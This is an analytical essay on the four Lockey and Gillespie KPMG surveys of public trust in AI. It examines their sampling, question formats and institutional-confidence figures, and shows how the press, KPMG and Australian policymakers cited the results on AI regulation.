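# Steven Lockey's survey evidence on public demand for AI regulation and on who is trusted to govern AI

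## The four surveys and how they put their questions

Steven Lockey is a researcher at Melbourne Business School, part of the University of Melbourne, who studies trust. Between 2020 and 2025, he and Nicole Gillespie, a professor of management there, published four surveys of public attitudes to artificial intelligence with the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. The surveys cover whether people trust AI systems, whether they think AI needs regulation, who should regulate it, whether current laws are enough, and which institutions deserve confidence. The results are mostly quoted as single percentages, but what can be concluded from each one depends on who answered and exactly what they read before answering.

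*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020) reported the first survey. Lockey, then a research fellow at the University of Queensland, was its first author. Gillespie was first author in 2021 and 2023, with Lockey as a co-author. By the fourth survey both had moved to Melbourne, and *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) lists them as leaders of the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. The findings are therefore the work of a team, and the survey percentages do not represent Lockey's own opinion about what governments should do.

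| Report | Fieldwork | Countries | Respondents | Lockey's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 June to 21 July 2020 | 1 (Australia) | 2,575 | First author |
| 2021 | 2020 | 5 | 6,054 | Co-author |
| 2023 | Late 2022 | 17 | Over 17,000 | Co-author |
| 2025 | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 47 | 48,340 | Co-author, joint leader with Gillespie |

The second survey added the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, as the University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced. For Australia, the team reused the mid-2020 answers behind the 2020 report, so matching Australian figures in the 2020 and 2021 reports are not evidence that opinion held steady.

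The last two surveys are better suited to comparisons over time because the team asked some questions the same way in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and again two years later. Its trend tables label these surveys "2022" and "2024", so "2022" there refers to the 2023 report. Different people answered each time, so the tables can show changes in a country's average but not in any individual's views.

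### Who answered

The team recruited respondents through research panels. A panel company signs up people willing to fill in questionnaires, usually for a small reward, and invites enough from each group to make the sample resemble the country on a few attributes. Here the attributes were age, gender and region, which the team checked against official statistics. For the 2025 report, the survey company Dynata provided the panels, and between 1,001 and 1,098 people took part in each country.

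Matching of this kind guarantees resemblance only on the matched attributes. Lockey and colleagues also made one comparison closer to the subject. In their sample, 43 per cent had downloaded COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app, compared with 44 per cent in an Australian National University survey from May 2020. This is modest evidence that the panel was neither unusually keen on government technology nor unusually wary of it.

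Online surveys still miss people who are offline. This gap probably matters more in a survey about AI than in one about electricity prices, because the missing people are the least likely to have used AI. It is hard to guess which way their absence shifts the answers on regulation, since someone who never goes online might want strict rules or might have no view at all.

In some countries the matching itself fell short in 2025. The team had trouble reaching people over 65 in eight of them:

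| Country | Over-65s expected (%) | Over-65s in the sample (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | 27 | 11 |
| Portugal | 27 | 17 |
| Greece | 27 | 16 |
| Lithuania | 25 | 14 |
| Israel | 18 | 11 |
| China | 17 | 10 |
| Türkiye | 13 | 7 |
| Egypt | 9 | 5 |

On Melbourne Business School's web page for the study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) call this under-representation of older people "slight". That understates it for Slovenia, where the sample had fewer than half the older people it needed. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were also more urban than their countries' populations, and the team could not find reliable location data for Slovenia or the United Arab Emirates.

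Education is a bigger problem than age, and it was not among the matched attributes. The 2025 samples in the emerging economies (the team follows the International Monetary Fund's grouping) tend to have too many university graduates. Adding up the degree-holders in the team's demographic table gives 87 per cent of the sample in India, 82 in Egypt, 78 in Nigeria and 76 in China. These four countries are also among the most trusting of AI in the survey. To address this problem, Gillespie and colleagues reran their comparisons between countries with statistical controls for age and education, and the differences remained. This supports the broad contrast between richer and poorer countries, but the controls leave the national percentages unchanged. They also rely on very few respondents without degrees. In India, roughly 130 such respondents represent most of the adult population.

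Each country in the 2025 report supplied about a thousand people, so Estonia counts for as much as India in the worldwide averages. In the 17 emerging economies, 80 per cent of respondents use AI regularly, compared with 58 per cent in the 30 advanced ones. Weighting each country equally gives 66 per cent, the report's overall figure. The report's worldwide shares of "people" are therefore averages of 47 national samples, nearly two thirds of them from advanced economies, and not estimates for the world's population.

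For the same reason, comparing the 2023 and 2025 headline figures is a poor way to look for change. Only four of the 17 countries in the earlier survey were emerging economies (Brazil, China, India and South Africa), so a worldwide average could shift simply because more countries were added. The team restricts its trend analysis to the 17 countries surveyed both times.

### Tick boxes and agreement scales

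Most of the governance figures come from two types of question. In a tick-all-that-apply question, respondents mark every option they favour from a list. The 2020 survey asked this way who should regulate AI, with the options of the government, co-regulation (industry and government sharing the work), existing regulators, industry, and "Regulation is not needed". In an agree-disagree question, respondents rate a statement on a scale from strong disagreement through a neutral midpoint to strong agreement.

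The two forms can give very different results for the same opinions. Suppose 55 of a town's 100 residents want a caretaker for the playground, 25 don't care either way, and 20 are against it.

The council first asks who should look after the playground and lets people tick any of four answers: the council, the residents' association, a private firm, or no caretaker needed. The 55 supporters choose a caretaker, and so do the 25 who don't care, because the list has no option for them. Five of the opponents tick "the council" because they would prefer it if somebody has to do the job. Only 15 people tick "no caretaker needed", so the council can report that 85 per cent want a caretaker.

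Next it asks residents whether they agree with the statement "The playground needs a caretaker." The 55 supporters agree. Ten of the residents who don't care also agree, because they tend to agree with most statements, which makes 65. When it reverses the statement to "The playground does not need a caretaker", the same ten agree again, so only the 55 supporters count as in favour of a caretaker.

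Those ten residents show what survey researchers call acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In the example, acquiescence moves the result by ten points. The list moves the result by far more because it has no neutral option and counts any tick as support.

Both effects are relevant to the real surveys. The 96 per cent of Australians reported as expecting AI regulation in 2020 includes everyone except the 4 per cent who ticked "Regulation is not needed". The ticks also don't show which option respondents most preferred, because nobody had to choose only one. The shares for the five options in that question add up to 231 per cent, so the average respondent ticked more than two. The format can also understate support for an option, because an unmarked option counts as not chosen even if the respondent ticked the first one that looked sensible and moved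 on.

To measure perceived adequacy, meaning how far people think current laws and safeguards make the use of AI safe, Lockey and colleagues asked how much people agreed with five statements, including "The current law helps me feel that the use of AI is safe". Agreeing with any of the five means being satisfied with the rules. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, would therefore make the law look better than people think it is, so it is not a good explanation for any dissatisfaction found with these questions. The questions about confidence in institutions are less exposed to acquiescence because respondents rate their confidence instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement.

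On the 2025 survey's seven-point scales, the "agree" share typically combines "somewhat agree", "agree" and "strongly agree", so a large majority can consist mostly of people with a mild preference. In 2025 the team also dropped "don't know" answers and recalculated the percentages whenever those answers made up less than 5 per cent of the total, while the 2020 charts generally show them alongside the other answers. This can account for a difference of a point or two between the surveys, but not for a large gap.

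Before the 2025 fieldwork, the team ran two pilots, with 751 and 793 people. It had professional translators translate each questionnaire into the local language and others translate it back. To screen out careless answers, it removed people who finished suspiciously fast and placed attention checks at two points in the survey. It also removed respondents who gave the same answer all the way down the page if they failed one of the checks. This screening catches inattention much better than it catches a tendency to agree, because a person who read attentively and agreed with everything would have stayed in the sample.

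### Hospitals, hiring and AI in general

Many of the questions were about a particular use of AI. In 2020 the team randomly assigned respondents to answer a subset of questions about either AI in general or one of four applications: healthcare diagnosis, human resources, predictive policing and personal investment. In 2025 the categories were generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images), healthcare, human resources and AI in general, with about equal numbers of respondents in each. Respondents first read a short description of their application.

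This design is sensible because "AI" means very different things to different people, but the descriptions are not entirely neutral. The 2025 healthcare description introduces a system "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which suggests to respondents who know nothing about the system that it works. None of the descriptions of the three applications mentions errors.

The team then usually pools the answers into one figure. In 2020 it merged the answers for the four applications when they did not differ substantively, and merged those with the answers for AI in general when that made no meaningful difference either. But Australians' views on whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks varied widely with the kind of AI they were asked about. For AI in general, 43 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the risks and 26 per cent thought the reverse. For a specific application, the figures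 were 32 and 36 per cent. This second pair of figures combines applications that people judged differently. In healthcare AI, 42 per cent saw more benefit than risk, while in AI for human resources, 42 per cent saw more risk than benefit.

Pooling is less of a problem for the governance questions. In 2020, Lockey and colleagues found no substantive difference between AI in general and the specific applications in how people rated the adequacy of current safeguards, so pooling probably had little effect on that result.

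"No difference" has a technical meaning in the 2025 analysis. Gillespie and colleagues reported a difference between applications, or between countries, only if it accounted for at least 3 per cent of the variation in answers. For two groups of equal size, the averages must be about a third of a standard deviation apart to meet that threshold. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a gap of nearly half a point could go unreported. The threshold keeps out trivial findings, since almost any difference is statistically significant in a survey with 48,340 respondents, but it also means that applications with no reported difference didn't necessarily score alike. For changes over time, the team dropped the threshold and reported any statistically significant shift, reasoning that even a small one can point to a real trend in the population when a survey is repeated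 with fresh samples.

The mix of applications also changed. The late 2022 survey had no questions about generative AI, while about a quarter of the 2025 respondents answered only about generative AI. The trend analysis excludes those answers and uses only those about AI in general, in healthcare and in human resources. This is another reason to measure changes from the trend tables rather than by comparing the surveys' headline figures.

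### Who paid

KPMG has been part of the programme from the start. The University of Queensland and KPMG Australia jointly published the 2020 report, which lists five KPMG staff as advisers, and Gillespie was then the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust. In the 2023 report, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Curtis and colleagues acknowledge an Australian government research grant as well as the grant attached to the KPMG chair. One of that report's five authors is A. Akbari, presumably the Ali Akbari whom the 2020 report lists as KPMG Australia's lead for AI capability. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2025 report.

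In 2023 the Queensland team said it had led the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the research. The 2025 report describes the research as "conducted independently by the university research team" and says the team took advice from an outside group while keeping its independence. The three KPMG staff listed as contacts in the report all sat on that group, and one of them has the title Global Trusted AI Transformation Leader.

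A firm with someone in that job evidently treats trustworthy AI as a line of business, and some of the findings would be convenient for it. Four in five respondents in 2025 said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurance mechanisms, which included independent assurance by a third party. The 2020 survey had similar questions, all beginning "I would be more willing to use an AI system if..." and then naming an ethics review, a certificate or a code of conduct. Between 71 and 80 per cent agreed with each. It is hard to see why many people would disagree, since respondents give up nothing in return for the safeguards and people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content.

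None of this suggests that anyone distorted a result. If the funding had an influence, it was more likely on the choice of questions. In that respect, the findings on assurance deserve more suspicion than those on government regulation, because a consulting firm has no obvious reason to prefer one answer about regulation.

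## Which institutions people trust to use and govern AI

People can want an institution to regulate AI without trusting it to do the job well, so Lockey and colleagues asked about trust separately. In 2020 they asked Australians to rate their confidence in each of several institutions "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". They also asked about confidence in each institution to "regulate and govern" AI in the public's best interests. Answers ranged from no confidence to complete confidence, with moderate confidence in the middle.

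Australian answers in 2020, in per cent (the rest answered "don't know" or gave no answer):

| Institution | Develop and use: no or low | Moderate | High or complete | Regulate and govern: no or low | Moderate | High or complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 11 | 31 | 55 | 15 | 37 | 45 |
| Defence | 16 | 30 | 51 | 20 | 31 | 46 |
| Federal government | 32 | 37 | 28 | 30 | 36 | 32 |
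| State government | 33 | 37 | 27 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Technology companies | 31 | 33 | 34 | 43 | 30 | 25 |
| Commercial organisations | 37 | 37 | 24 | 45 | 33 | 19 |

Universities and defence lead on both questions, and commercial organisations come last on both. (The defence rows don't match exactly. The first question named the Australian Defence Forces and the second named "security and defence agencies", which is a broader group.)

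Lockey and colleagues concluded that Australians generally have less confidence in institutions to regulate AI than to develop and use it. This is true of universities, defence and companies, but not of the federal government, which 28 per cent were highly confident in to develop and use AI and 32 per cent to regulate it. That gap is small, but unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Confidence in technology companies was nine points lower for regulating AI than for developing and using it, which put them ahead of the federal government on use but behind it on regulation. This suggests that respondents noticed the difference between the two questions and thought it mattered.

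Lockey and colleagues attributed the low ratings for commercial organisations to their perceived motives. In the same survey, 76 per cent agreed that such organisations innovate with AI for financial gain, and only 35 per cent that they do so to benefit society. Perceived motives probably explain some of the low ratings, but 67 per cent also thought that government innovates with AI for financial reasons, and 57 per cent thought the same of non-profits. The published chart on motives has no figures for universities or defence, so it is impossible to tell whether the most trusted institutions are trusted more because people see them as less interested in money.

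### Where moderate confidence goes

About a third of respondents chose "moderate" confidence for almost every institution, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether it includes those answers. The summary of the 2020 report leaves them out and says that 24 per cent of Australians had high or complete confidence in commercial organisations to develop and use AI. The summary of the 2021 report includes them and reports 62 per cent for commercial organisations across five countries, of which 25 percentage points are high or complete confidence.

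Confidence in business barely changed between 2020 and 2021. The share of people with at least moderate confidence was 61 per cent in 2020 (37 moderate plus 24 high or complete) and 62 per cent in 2021. Without the moderate answers, the figures were 24 and 25 per cent. Confidence appears to more than double between the two summaries because only the 2021 summary counted moderate answers.

In 2020, moderate confidence was already being counted in some results and left out of others. Lockey and colleagues included it when they concluded in their report that a majority had "at least moderate confidence" in the government to regulate AI in the public's interest. A University of Queensland article about the survey also included it, putting Australians' confidence in the federal government and regulators to oversee AI at over 68 per cent. The report's summary left it out for commercial organisations.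 With moderate answers included, 52 per cent of Australians had confidence in these organisations too, even as regulators.

Counting "moderate" as confidence is defensible because the word means some confidence, whereas the neutral midpoint of an agree-disagree question means no view either way. But moderate confidence is a weak endorsement. Subtracting the "no or low" share from the "high or complete" share avoids having to decide what the middle answer means. On regulating and governing AI, this gives plus 30 points for universities, plus 26 for defence, plus 2 for the federal government, minus 18 for technology companies and minus 26 for commercial organisations. Australians in 2020 were about evenly split on the federal government as a regulator of AI, which isn't clear from either "32 per cent" or "68 per cent".

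The figures from the 2023 report use the looser count. The table below compares them with the 2020 answers, counted the same way. The Australian answers in the 2021 report are the same ones as in 2020.

At least moderate confidence to regulate and govern AI, in per cent:

| Institution | 2020 report (Australia) | 2023 report (17 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 82 | About 79 |
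| Security and defence agencies | 77 | About 76 |
| Government (federal, in Australia) | 68 | 60 to 66 |
| Technology companies | 55 | 60 to 66 |
| Commercial organisations | 52 | 60 to 66 |

The second column covers a different set of countries, so its higher figures for companies don't show that companies gained trust. Universities and defence were well ahead of everyone else in both surveys. The gap between government and companies was clear in Australia but almost absent from the 17-country averages.

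### What the 2025 report left out

In their latest report, Gillespie and colleagues published ratings only for confidence in institutions to develop and use AI, so the most recent published figures on who is trusted to regulate and govern AI come from fieldwork in late 2022. They also left defence off the list, added healthcare institutions, and asked about "big technology companies" instead of the 2020 list's "technology companies".

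Confidence to develop and use AI in the 2025 report, in per cent:

| Institution | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 58 | 65 |
| Big technology companies | 64 | 84 |
| Commercial organisations | 60 | 75 |

Government has the lowest figure of the three in both groups of countries, and in the emerging economies it trails big technology companies by 19 points. These ratings are about developing and using AI, so they don't show that the public would prefer to leave AI to the companies. In 2020, 67 per cent of Australians had at least moderate confidence in technology companies to develop and use AI, and 65 per cent had it in the federal government. On regulating and governing AI, the figures were 55 per cent for technology companies and 68 per cent for the federal government. The same pattern might hold in many of the 47 countries in the 2025 report, but the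 published ratings can't confirm this because the team no longer reports the question about regulating and governing AI.

The figures for the emerging economies are probably also somewhat too high for their populations as a whole. In 2020 a little over two in five Australians under 40 had high confidence in technology companies to develop and use AI, compared with fewer than three in ten older Australians. If age matters in the same way elsewhere, the shortage of over-65s in the 2025 samples from China, Egypt and Türkiye will have raised the ratings of technology companies there. The effect on the average for all 17 emerging economies is likely to be small, and far too small to explain a 20-point difference from the advanced economies.

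### Confidence in government on AI and in general

People's ratings of their government on AI may mostly reflect their general trust in government. In the 2023 report, Gillespie and her co-authors found correlations of 0.80 and 0.82 between general trust in government and confidence in government on AI, which means that the two measures share 64 and 67 per cent of their variation. Two differently worded questions about the same attitude often correlate no more strongly than that.

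The differences between countries fit this reading. Confidence in government on AI was high in China, India and Singapore and low in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Africa. These differences seem to match how people in those countries feel about their governments generally. They don't follow the division between advanced and emerging economies, because Singapore is an advanced economy and South Africa an emerging one. In China, some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise the government to a survey company, which would have raised both ratings.

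Such a strong correlation could mean that respondents know little about what their government does on AI and fall back on their general opinion of it. It could also mean that they are reasoning sensibly, since a government that is honest and competent in other matters is more likely to be so with AI. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. Either way, low confidence among Americans or Britons is poor evidence that they object to their government's AI policy in particular, and an unrelated scandal could lower the figure.

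General trust may also have affected the 2020 figures. The team surveyed people in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many may have felt unusually well disposed towards governments and scientists, so some of the confidence they expressed may have reflected the pandemic more than their views of AI. But general trust can't fully explain the results, because Australians rated the federal government slightly higher as a regulator than they did on the other question.

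### Wanting regulation from a government people doubt

In a 2020 survey by Steven Lockey and colleagues, 66 per cent of Australians chose the government as a body that should regulate AI, but only 32 per cent had high confidence in the federal government to do so.

The two figures conflict less than they appear to because the first includes lukewarm supporters, while the second counts only people with high or complete confidence. Including moderate answers raises the second figure to 68 per cent, almost the same as the first. The gap is not specific to government, since 59 per cent of respondents selected existing regulators but only 29 per cent had high confidence in them.

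The published totals don't show whether many people held both views, because they don't show how each person answered both questions. Sixty-six per cent of respondents ticked "The Government", and 30 per cent had no or low confidence in the federal government as a regulator. These figures add up to less than 100, so the two groups may not overlap at all, but it is also possible that everyone with no or low confidence ticked "The Government". The true overlap is presumably somewhere in between.

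People who held both views may have been consistent. Unlike universities and companies, governments can pass laws and impose fines. Someone with little faith in the government may still prefer it to the alternatives, and more Australians had no or low confidence in technology companies (43 per cent) and commercial organisations (45 per cent) as regulators than in the federal government. The question also asks about confidence that an institution will act in the public's best interests, so someone could give a low rating because they think officials are incompetent or because they think officials are competent but serve the wrong people.

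The team's own explanation is that people want an independent body to do the regulating. If so, independent bodies should inspire clearly more confidence than the government does, and the 2020 survey allows a rough test because its list of possible regulators was longer than the one in the table above:

| Possible regulator (2020) | No or low (%) | Moderate (%) | High or complete (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
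| Independent, government-funded bodies | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Federal government | 30 | 36 | 32 |
| Existing regulatory agencies | 27 | 41 | 29 |
| "AI partnership" | 28 | 38 | 27 |
| International organisations | 34 | 36 | 25 |
| Non-government scientific organisations | 30 | 38 | 24 |

The share of people with high confidence in independent, government-funded bodies is only two points higher than for the federal government. Scientific organisations outside government are at least as independent, yet they score lower than the government. These ratings suggest that independence alone doesn't earn much trust, though it remains a plausible explanation. Universities are the exception, but people know them far better than an unnamed "independent body". A named regulator with a track record might score higher or lower than that description did.

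### The advice to work with universities

Lockey and colleagues suggested that businesses and governments could respond to their low ratings by working with more trusted institutions, such as universities and research organisations. The 2020 report's conclusion also listed defence organisations as possible partners, but the University of Queensland's article left them out. Academics have an obvious interest in recommending partnerships with universities, although the survey ratings support the advice. Respondents who knew that a university was running the survey might have rated universities a little more favourably, but that is unlikely to account for such a large lead, and it wouldn't explain why defence organisations were rated just as highly.

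The weak point is the assumption that trust in one partner carries over to the other. The surveys measured confidence in each institution separately, not in a company working with a university. The closest test is the "AI partnership" item in the table above, which probably refers to the Partnership on AI, an association of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. Twenty-seven per cent of Australians had high confidence in it to regulate and govern AI, compared with 45 per cent for universities and 25 per cent for technology companies. When moderate confidence is included, the partnership reached 65 per cent and technology companies 55 per cent. Working with academics may therefore help companies a little, mainly by turning low confidence into moderate confidence. Few people are likely to have heard of the organisation, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to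 expect people to trust a partnership as much as a university. A university might also lose some trust if people come to see it as working for a technology company.

The high ratings are even weaker evidence of who Australians think should regulate AI. Of the respondents, 46 per cent had high confidence in security and defence agencies and 45 per cent in universities, but neither was an option when the team asked in 2020 who should regulate AI.

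## How the press and policymakers have used the figures

### An independent regulator for Australia

In *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*, the Australian technology site iTnews presented the 2023 report as a call for more regulation in Australia and, in particular, for a new AI regulator independent of government departments and industry. James Mabbott, the partner in charge of KPMG Futures, told the site that people expect Australia to have such a regulator.

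Curtis and Lockey's *Regulation is key to responsible AI, but what might this look like?* (2023) reports that 72 per cent of Australian respondents agreed that an independent AI regulator should regulate AI, and 72 per cent agreed that the government, existing regulators or both should. So Mabbott was right that most Australians expected an independent regulator, but he could equally have said that they expected existing regulators to take on AI. iTnews didn't mention the second result. The passage it quoted from the report calls for "an appropriate regulatory and legal framework", which Australia could build with or without a new body.

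The emphasis on a new regulator may have come from the interview. The University of Queensland's *Most Australians don't trust AI in the workplace* (2023) opened instead with the finding that only 40 per cent of Australians trust the use of AI at work.

The 2025 results would be a poor basis for the same headline. Respondents rated five proposals for who should regulate AI, and a dedicated, independent regulator had the least support, with 64 per cent agreeing across the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that people in most countries prefer regulation by national government, or by government and industry together. By then, KPMG Australia's public message was also milder. In Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*, the firm's spokesman, Munnelly, suggested building on Australia's voluntary AI safety standards and expanding safeguards in line with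 international law. He also mentioned that KPMG Australia had obtained a certificate for its own management of AI.

### The "public mandate"

The summary of the 2025 report says there is a "strong public mandate" for AI regulation, citing the 70 per cent of respondents who agreed that regulation is needed. In the University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie instead describes a mandate for "stronger" regulation. Two other versions of the release, one on Jersey Finance's *Global Study* page and one in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times (2025), extend the mandate to "national and international" regulation and support it with different numbers.

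| Version | What the mandate is for | Figure given in support |
|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, summary | AI regulation | 70% say regulation is necessary |
| University of Melbourne, quoting Gillespie | Stronger regulation and governance | None in the quotation |
| Jersey Finance | National and international regulation | 43% say current regulation is adequate |
| The New Times | National and international regulation | 70% say regulation is needed |

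The 43 per cent figure is poor evidence for a worldwide mandate, because more people agreed that current laws and safeguards are adequate (43 per cent) than disagreed (38 per cent), while 19 per cent were neutral. The argument is much stronger for Australia, where 56 per cent disagreed and 30 per cent agreed. The 70 per cent figure is better evidence, but the statement behind it was only that regulation of AI "is needed". It didn't mention national or international rules, and someone who thinks existing regulation is about right could agree with it.

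The release counts undecided people as unwilling when it reports that more than half of people are "unwilling" to trust AI. Forty-six per cent were willing, but the other 54 per cent include people who were unsure. The report itself calls the 54 per cent "wary".

KPMG's local firms added comments for places the survey did not cover. According to the Jersey version, nobody in the Crown Dependencies took part. Rwanda was also not among the 47 countries surveyed, but in the Rwandan version a KPMG partner says that Africa is embracing AI "with purpose", citing Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. This is weak evidence about the continent because the Egyptian and Nigerian samples were mostly graduates.

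Calling the findings a "mandate" overstates them. In politics, the word usually means that voters chose one programme over its rivals and authorised a government to carry it out. Survey respondents could agree with all five proposals for who should regulate AI, including regulation by the industry itself, and majorities in almost every country endorsed each one. The statement that regulation is needed mentioned no drawbacks, such as higher prices or a longer wait for a useful medical tool, and respondents did not have to rank AI against housing or hospitals to agree with it.

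Gillespie and colleagues note that other independent surveys also found a strong desire for regulation, so the 70 per cent figure is unlikely to be peculiar to one questionnaire. But further polls would support the claim of a mandate only if they measured what people would give up for regulation, or whether it would affect their vote.

Melbourne Business School reports that 77 per cent of Australians think AI regulation is necessary, while only 49 per cent have moderate or high interest in learning more about AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. People can want AI regulated without wanting to learn about it, so these results are consistent. They are slight evidence that support for regulation could be wide without being a high priority.

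### From "laws" to "stricter laws"

The 2025 report puts public support for action on AI-generated misinformation at 87 per cent, which matches the average of three results. Eighty-eight per cent agreed there should be laws to prevent its spread, 86 per cent that news and social media companies should check facts more thoroughly, and 86 per cent that those companies should make AI-generated content detectable.

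The report's summary says that 87 per cent want "laws", although its main text also uses "stronger laws". The university's release uses only the second wording. *Global study reveals public trust is lagging growing AI adoption* (Knowles, 2025) says that the same people called for stricter laws. The figure is still nearly right, since the result for laws alone was one point higher. The change in meaning is larger, because a person could want laws against misinformation and be content with existing ones.

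The release also says there is a "clear public demand" for international law, without giving the figure, which was 76 per cent. The next sentence contains the 87 per cent, which a hurried reader could easily take as the figure for international law.

### The authors' advice and the government's decisions

Lockey and his co-authors have themselves argued for regulation. After the first survey, Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey wrote in *Australians have low trust in artificial intelligence* that the findings highlighted the need to strengthen Australia's legal framework for AI. In 2023 Curtis and Lockey recommended the European Union's proposed AI Act as a model. It would sort uses of AI by risk, ban some, and impose strict requirements on others, such as AI in law enforcement.

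That recommendation is respectable, but it came from the authors' expertise. The survey results they cited covered who should regulate AI and whether safeguards are sufficient (35 per cent of Australians thought so), but did not cover sorting uses by risk. Similarly, the 2025 report recommends that policymakers "accelerate" national and international regulation, although none of its published questions on regulation is about how fast governments should move.

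The 2025 report's advice to tell people about existing law has firmer support. Across the 47 countries, 83 per cent of respondents knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, and in Australia the figure was 90 per cent. Many people were therefore rating the adequacy of rules they had never heard of. Publicity might raise those ratings without any change in the law, or lower them if people found the rules weak.

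Australian governments had linked regulation with trust before the 2023 report. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Positioning Australia as a leader in digital economy regulation* (2022) argued that Australians would accept AI more readily if they thought it was regulated effectively, and that this would increase uptake. The paper doesn't cite Lockey's surveys, although the first two reports were already available.

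KPMG, one of the survey's sponsors, used the figures in the next consultation. Its 2023 submission to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued for the right mix of laws, citing the finding that only about two in five people thought current rules were adequate. The department received more than 500 submissions and concluded that existing regulatory frameworks did not fully address the risks of AI. Because so many submissions addressed the same subject, that conclusion alone is not evidence that the survey changed anyone's mind.

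In November 2024 the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, and said the list of high-risk uses should include general-purpose models such as large language models. Curtis and Lockey had advised something similar, but the committee took the option from the government's own proposals paper on mandatory safeguards.

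In its response to the committee, the Australian Government (2026) instead said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. It is spending 29.8 million Australian dollars over four years on an AI Safety Institute, which will test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. The government said the institute "will not be a regulator". The response also included a list of changes to existing law, such as a planned duty of care for technology companies and a requirement, from 10 December 2026, for privacy policies to disclose certain automated decisions.

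The response doesn't cite the surveys, but either side could use their results. A minister could point out that 80 per cent of Australians wanted the government or existing regulators to oversee AI, which is roughly what the plan provides. A critic could answer that only 30 per cent thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. Respondents never chose between a new AI law and amendments to old ones, so the figures can't settle the dispute.

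On misinformation, the government introduced a bill in 2024 to prohibit misleading electoral communications and require labels on material altered digitally, including with AI. It now says it will consider changes to electoral law after a parliamentary inquiry into the 2025 election. An official taskforce found that AI had not interfered with the running of that election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the result. In the 2025 survey, 64 per cent of people worldwide were concerned that AI-powered bots or AI-generated content were manipulating elections. The two findings are compatible because the survey measured concern about elections in general, not interference in a particular one.

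### Whether better regulation raises trust and adoption

People who cite the surveys most often argue that better regulation makes people trust AI, and that people who trust AI are more willing to use it. This argument appeals to governments that want both safety and growth. The *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* from Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, groups several proposals, including a digital duty of care, under the aim of building public trust "to unlock adoption".

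Curtis and colleagues wrote that the "strongest driver" of trust in AI in the 2020 survey was the belief that current laws are adequate. iTnews made a similar causal claim in covering the 2023 report, attributing Australians' low trust largely to a perceived lack of safeguards.

The 2025 report supports the argument with structural equation modelling, a technique that estimates several linked relationships at once. Researchers first decide the direction of each link between concepts, then use the data to estimate its strength. Gillespie and colleagues modelled four factors as influencing trust, and trust as influencing acceptance of AI. They also allowed each factor to influence acceptance directly.

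The first two columns of numbers below are the report's coefficients. The total is a factor's direct link to acceptance plus its indirect link through trust. The indirect link is the factor's link to trust multiplied by 0.43, the strength of the link between trust and acceptance.

| Factor | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions: adequacy of safeguards and confidence in organisations | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
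| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Perceived risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The coefficients appear to be standardised, since they are used to rank the factors. If so, 0.62 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the institutional factor are predicted to score 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, with the other factors held equal, which is a strong relationship. The institutional factor's lead is much smaller for acceptance, with expected benefits close behind.

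The model's coefficient of 0.62 is often the wrong number to use in arguments about law, because the institutional factor combines the belief that current safeguards are sufficient with confidence in governments, companies, universities and healthcare institutions to develop and use AI in the public interest. Someone could score higher because they have more confidence in hospitals, without changing their view of any law. The belief that safeguards are sufficient does correlate with trust on its own, at 0.67, so the law may well matter, but the 0.62 can't be read as the effect of regulation.

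The direction of causation is a bigger difficulty. Each person answered all the questions in one sitting, and people who already trust AI may conclude that whatever rules exist must be good enough. A generally trusting or optimistic person might also rate both AI and the rules highly. Some of the questions also overlap. One statement about adequacy says that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, which is close to asking about trust itself. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge in their methods appendix that causality "cannot and should not be inferred", but they use the words "drivers" and "influence" throughout the main text. They say that a similar model fitted their previous survey, which is reassuring about the strength of the relationship but doesn't establish its direction.

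Even if believing the law is adequate raises trust, a stricter law may not produce that belief. The EU had passed its AI Act before the 2025 fieldwork, but the first provisions did not apply until February 2025, after the survey had closed. The same AI law was therefore due to take effect in Latvia and Finland, yet 52 per cent of Latvians considered current laws and safeguards adequate, compared with 23 per cent of Finns. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had guidelines but no comprehensive AI legislation, the figure was 68 per cent. Differences between the countries' samples and in general trust in government could explain much of this variation. Still, people's satisfaction with the rules seems to be a poor indicator of how strict those rules are.

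The model's final outcome is acceptance, meaning how far people accept and approve of AI systems, rather than adoption. People can use a tool they don't much trust. In the 17 countries surveyed in both late 2022 and late 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 per cent, while average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys probably explains much of the increase in use. Trust might still make some people use AI more, but adoption evidently rose without an increase in trust.

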